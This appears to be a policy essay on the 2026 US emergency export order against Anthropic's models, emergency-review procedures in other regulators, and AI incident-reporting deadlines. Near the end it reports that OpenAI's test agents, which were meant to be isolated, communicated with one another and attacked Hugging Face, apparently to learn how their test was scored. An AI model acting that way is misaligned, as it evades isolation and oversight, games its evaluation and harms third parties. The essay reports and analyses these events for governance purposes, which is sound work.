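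On that date Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), relaying Reuters, says the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

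Anthropic had also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks more harmless requests. Officials can say that the order got a weakness fixed in under three weeks, while Anthropic can say that it fixed a harmless one to get its products back. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This makes a worldwide shutdown look excessive, although strong safeguards can still have one serious weakness.

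### The legal basis and the courts

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but had never issued one this broad.

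Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to foreigners of every nationality and identified no such use. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

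It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. Giving a foreigner the model's weights probably would. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Officials could argue that a rival might collect enough answers to train a copy. According to the essay, this argument would probably fail, because sharing a program's machine-readable code with a foreigner in the United States is not an export under the rules, even though a skilled engineer could partly reconstruct the original code from it.

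A court might never decide the point, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the law people usually use to challenge federal agencies. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo*, Katsas (2022) explained that the challenger, a Chinese textile company the department had restricted over alleged forced labour, had to show that officials had plainly broken a clear and mandatory prohibition. Ordinary mistakes about the law or the facts are not enough. The judge repeated an earlier court's description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate attempt with little chance of success.

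Under this test, Anthropic could have proved that Amazon's finding was worthless and still lost. A constitutional claim like the one in *Ralls* might have won the company notice and access to the unclassified evidence, but a court would have needed time to hear the claim.

Legion LegalTech, a customer, filed the first lawsuit and asked a judge on 23 June to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company said losing access was threatening its survival. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the suit produced no ruling on whether the order was lawful.

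At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, said the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law required none. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications but do not have to approve "is informed" letters. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the decision, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

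Kessler may be right about the law, and officials facing an immediate attack could reasonably skip a meeting on a Friday evening. It is harder to see why they could not hold one in the next 18 days. He also told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the government's voluntary testing framework. The order can therefore influence other companies, even though no court has examined it.

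### Emergency orders in aviation and nuclear safety

Other American safety agencies can also act first and hear objections later, but the law gives people a way to force a review.

In an emergency, the Federal Aviation Administration can immediately ground a pilot or airline by suspending or revoking their certificate, but it must give its reasons. Under the U.S. Code (2020), anyone affected then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, to review whether an emergency exists. The board must decide within five days of the request. If it finds no emergency, the order stops applying while the rest of the case continues.

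The person affected also has ten days to appeal against the order itself, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Petition for review of Administrator's determination of emergency* (2010). NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals* says the hearing must finish within 30 days and the board must reach a final decision within 60 days of the appeal. Anyone still dissatisfied can go to a federal appeals court. Congress added the quick review in 2000. Before that, someone grounded without good cause might have waited two months for anyone outside the agency to check whether there was an emergency.

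The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can issue orders that take effect immediately if it states why safety requires this. The recipient can demand a prompt hearing and ask a panel of judges to suspend the order in the meantime, arguing that it rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" rather than adequate evidence. The recipient has to start the challenge and present evidence, but NRC staff must ultimately persuade the judges, according to the agency's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015).

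These challenges sometimes succeed. In August 2020 the commission banned Joseph Shea from nuclear work with immediate effect. He filed a challenge four weeks later, and NRC judges granted it. In NRC's *In the Matter of Safety Light Corporation* (2005), however, the judges left the immediate suspension of the Pennsylvania company's licences in force, 45 days after the commission's staff had ordered it.

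The Commerce Department has a similar procedure, the temporary denial order, which it can use to stop an imminent breach of export rules. eCFR's *Temporary denials* requires the department to publish the order, explain why it acted without a hearing, and limit the order to 180 days unless renewed. The company can appeal to an administrative law judge, who has ten working days to make a recommendation, and a senior Commerce official must decide within five more. This procedure did not fit the June case, because nobody had accused Anthropic of breaking export rules, but it shows that the department can give public reasons and meet deadlines in urgent cases.

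### Applying the deadlines to June

The table applies two of these timetables to the order against Anthropic. It assumes the company would have filed its aviation-style petition and appeal on 14 June, the last day for the petition, and its export appeal on the next working day. The export dates allow for two public holidays.

| Date | What happened | Under the aviation rules | Under the rules for export denial orders |
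|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 12 June | Letter arrives; Anthropic switches off both models | Order takes effect with reasons | Order takes effect; reasons are public |
| Sunday 14 June | | Petition and appeal filed | |
| Monday 15 June | | | Appeal filed |
| Friday 19 June | | Ruling due on whether there is an emergency | |
| Monday 22 June | | | Department's reply due |
| Tuesday 23 June | Customer sues | | |
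| Friday 26 June | Lutnick partly restores Mythos 5 | | |
| Tuesday 30 June | Lutnick lifts all restrictions | | Judge's recommendation due |
| Wednesday 8 July | | | Final decision due |
| Tuesday 14 July | | Hearing must be over | |
| Thursday 13 August | | Final decision due | |

If the nuclear judges had taken as long over Anthropic's case as they did over Safety Light's, Anthropic would have waited until 27 July for a ruling on whether the order could apply in the meantime.

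Negotiation therefore ended the order sooner than most of these procedures would have. But Anthropic was negotiating while its newest models were switched off, with officials who could keep them off indefinitely. A deadline would have put some of the pressure on the government.

Only the aviation ruling on 19 June would have come early enough to make much difference, and it might not have settled the main dispute. The NTSB says in *Practice and procedures* that the quick review cannot be used to contest the facts behind an order. This is fairly sensible in aviation, because an inspector's allegation about an aircraft may take weeks to investigate. But in June, the argument about urgency depended on whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything they could not get from other models. An AI tribunal could ask a government laboratory to run the same few requests on those models, probably within five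 days.

Rasser wants Congress to create a security agency that could carry out a 72-hour emergency review, impose temporary restrictions, and then publish a written determination within 30 days. The government would have the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. He answers the worry about speed by pointing out that the agency would be checking one specific claim against tests it had already done, not evaluating the whole model from scratch.

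Seventy-two hours may still be too long if someone is already using the model in an attack. An agency could restrict access first and then start the 72-hour period. It would need a narrower remedy than a worldwide shutdown, such as requiring a patch or limiting access to the affected feature.

Once an order lapses, there may also be no ruling on whether it was justified. In February 2026 a Belgian businessman, Hans De Geetere, appealed against a temporary denial order from August 2022. The judge recommended dismissing the appeal as moot, according to the Federal Register (2026), because there was no longer an order to overturn. De Geetere had waited more than three years, but an order lasting 18 days could expire before even a prompt appellant got an answer. The law should therefore require a written determination of whether each emergency order was justified, including those officials have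 withdrawn.

In the 40-task case, the minister could delay the model for seven days while an outside specialist re-marked the answers. If the specialist found only 23 solutions, the delay would end. The minister could also make a release provisional if the model runs only on the developer's computers, as Anthropic's shutdown showed, but not if the developer has published the model's files.

### How far to trust the executive in an emergency

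In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that judges and legislators should defer to the executive in an emergency because officials have secret information and can act quickly. Judges, they say, know less than usual about a new kind of threat and may block a necessary measure because it doesn't fit ordinary rules. Posner and Vermeule accept that officials make mistakes and can panic, but they argue that judges and legislators can too, and are unlikely to strike a better balance between security and liberty.

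They also doubt that governments keep emergency powers forever, since American wartime restrictions have usually ended with the war. The June order fits that pattern, as Lutnick lifted it after 18 days. But he kept the legal theory behind the order, and Kessler soon began mentioning that theory to encourage other companies to cooperate.

In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Posner and Vermeule argue that politics restrains presidents more than law does. For instance, a president who wants people to trust a secret decision can bring in respected outsiders or members of the other party. This reasonably describes a president who needs public support, but voters can react only to what they know. They learned of the June order because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg obtained the letter.

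The case for deference is also weaker when officials do not have better information than everyone else. Amazon found the bypass, Anthropic knew the model best, and Kessler's bureau relied on another part of the department for its assessment. The administration was in court with Anthropic over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk. As Rasser argues, one can want an independent check without believing that the order was retaliation, because sound evidence would have passed that check.

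The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman (a different Ackerman wrote the World Bank paper on accountability) would let the executive act alone only briefly. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) and *Before the Next Attack* (2006), written with terrorism in mind, he proposes that emergency powers lapse after a week or two unless the legislature votes to continue them. A simple majority could extend them for about two months. Each further two-month extension would need a larger majority, first 60%, then 70%, then 80%. South Africa's constitution has a simpler rule. The first extension needs a majority, and later ones need 60%.

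Because the required majority rises, an ever smaller minority can end the emergency. A president can probably persuade most legislators in the week after an attack, but needs convincing evidence to keep the support of four-fifths of them half a year later. Ackerman would also give opposition members a majority on the committees that oversee emergency measures, and compensate innocent people the government had detained.

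Posner and Vermeule think that frightened legislators would approve early extensions too easily and that a minority might later end measures the country still needed. David Cole, another law professor, objected that Ackerman relied too much on legislators and too little on courts, although legislators have often failed to protect unpopular minorities.

Under Ackerman's scheme, Congress would have had to vote on the June order by 26 June. That would have made officials explain themselves, but several hundred legislators are badly placed to decide whether one model's safeguards work. It would make more sense for them to vote on the emergency power itself, through a law that expires unless a larger majority renews it each time, and leave individual orders to a specialist tribunal. Making the government compensate developers for baseless delays could also help. Officials would then have a reason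 to check the marks, though they might also hesitate to stop a dangerous model.

### Agreeing on triggers in advance

Officials have less to argue about in an emergency if they have already agreed on what counts as one. The threshold of 24 tasks is an example of a trigger set in advance. Hoefer notes that CAISI was already testing frontier models before June, but there was no published standard for which findings would lead to which restrictions.

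Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed scoring each method of bypassing safeguards by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. In the most severe cases, the developer would start limiting the damage as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Rasser adds a scale of government responses, from a patch and monitoring for a narrow bypass to an emergency order for an acute threat.

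If such a scale had existed in June, Anthropic and Sacks would still have disagreed, but mostly about a single score that a laboratory could check. The proposal measures a bypass against what is already available, which favours Anthropic's position. Hoefer describes a serious alternative, in which a government restricts any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that it is new may mean waiting too long. But a government that applied this approach consistently would restrict many models already on sale.

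A trigger also covers only the dangers its writers foresaw. Anthropic's scale covers cases where users trick a released model. It had no category for an incident that happened less than two weeks after Anthropic published the proposal, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally attacked another company without any outside user asking them to.

Officials therefore need some power to act on dangers that no rule describes, and it will be the easiest power to abuse. One safeguard is to make such orders expire sooner than those based on a published trigger. If an official relies on a published trigger, a tribunal needs to check only whether the finding meets it. Without one, the official should have to explain within a few days why the danger is real and why the existing rules don't cover it, and then propose a new trigger for public comment.

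### Britain's scientific advisers in the pandemic

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the British government said repeatedly that it was following the science, but it would not name the scientists advising it. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) met in private. In April 2020 its co-chair, Patrick Vallance, told a parliamentary committee that the decision to withhold members' names followed advice from the government's centre for protecting national infrastructure. The stated aims were to keep members safe and shield them from lobbying.

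The danger was real, as strangers later harassed some of the best-known advisers. But secrecy also hid facts that the public had good reason to know. In late April the *Guardian* revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief political adviser, had attended SAGE meetings. The government published most of the names on 4 May and began publishing minutes at the end of the month.

Outsiders could then ask whether the group had the right mix of disciplines and compare its advice with what ministers did. David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up a rival group called Independent SAGE, which met in public. The official group kept working after publication, which suggests that the government could have named willing members much earlier and withheld the names of those who felt at risk.

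Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic found too little disagreement inside government as well. In its first report, published in July 2024, it concluded that advisers on preparedness lacked the freedom to express differing views, that groupthink often undermined their advice, and that ministers did not challenge that advice enough. It recommended regular use of "red teams", outsiders who challenge the prevailing assumptions before a decision is made.

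The second report, in November 2025, judged the government's early response to be "too little, too late". Citing modelling, it said that locking down one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. Such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how people would have behaved. The inquiry also criticised a toxic culture at the centre of government, in which the loudest people prevailed and colleagues, particularly women, often went unheard.

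The inquiry recommended recruiting SAGE's experts openly, and limiting how long emergency powers last and reporting on them regularly to Parliament. An AI institute could adopt both ideas with little effort. It could also give the minister a short written case against each urgent recommendation, like the critical report that OpenAI has proposed for training runs.

The second report came more than five years after the decisions it examined. An inquiry that slow can improve the next emergency plan, but it comes too late to help anyone contest a decision while the decision still matters.

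### Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

Newer AI rules ask companies to report serious incidents within days.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The state's emergency services office | 15 days after discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 24 hours to a suitable authority |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state | 72 hours |
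| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

These are deadlines for telling regulators, who may keep the reports confidential. California's office, for example, will publish only anonymised yearly summaries. The public may never learn that a particular company reported an incident, let alone whether it did so on time.

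The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows other limits. OpenAI's agents carried it out between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Under the EU code, a five-day deadline starting from that date would have expired on 25 July. California's law might not have required any report, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and a break-in at a software company may involve none of these.

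A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also gives it little reason to look for one. A regulator could deal with this by asking why nobody recognised earlier signs, such as the unauthorised traffic that OpenAI's engineers saw in May.

On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on the attack. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how OpenAI was scoring their test. OpenAI would probably have struggled to convince people of this by itself, because the explanation makes the agents sound less malicious.

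The reports came six weeks after the attack, which is slow for a company that needs to secure its systems but fast compared with a public inquiry. They were detailed enough for outside researchers to challenge. But OpenAI controlled the underlying records, and no law required it to show them to METR or Redwood. Hugging Face could describe the attack from its side, but a victim with fewer engineers might have had nothing to compare with the attacker's account.

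OpenAI also delayed telling Australia about a breach involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Data breach laws generally require the organisation that holds the data to notify people, but that organisation may not know about the breach. A report to an office in California or Brussels might not reach it either. The developer should first call whoever runs the affected system, within hours and before finishing its investigation, because they may be the only people who can fix the vulnerability or warn patients. The developer can send regulators the full explanation later.
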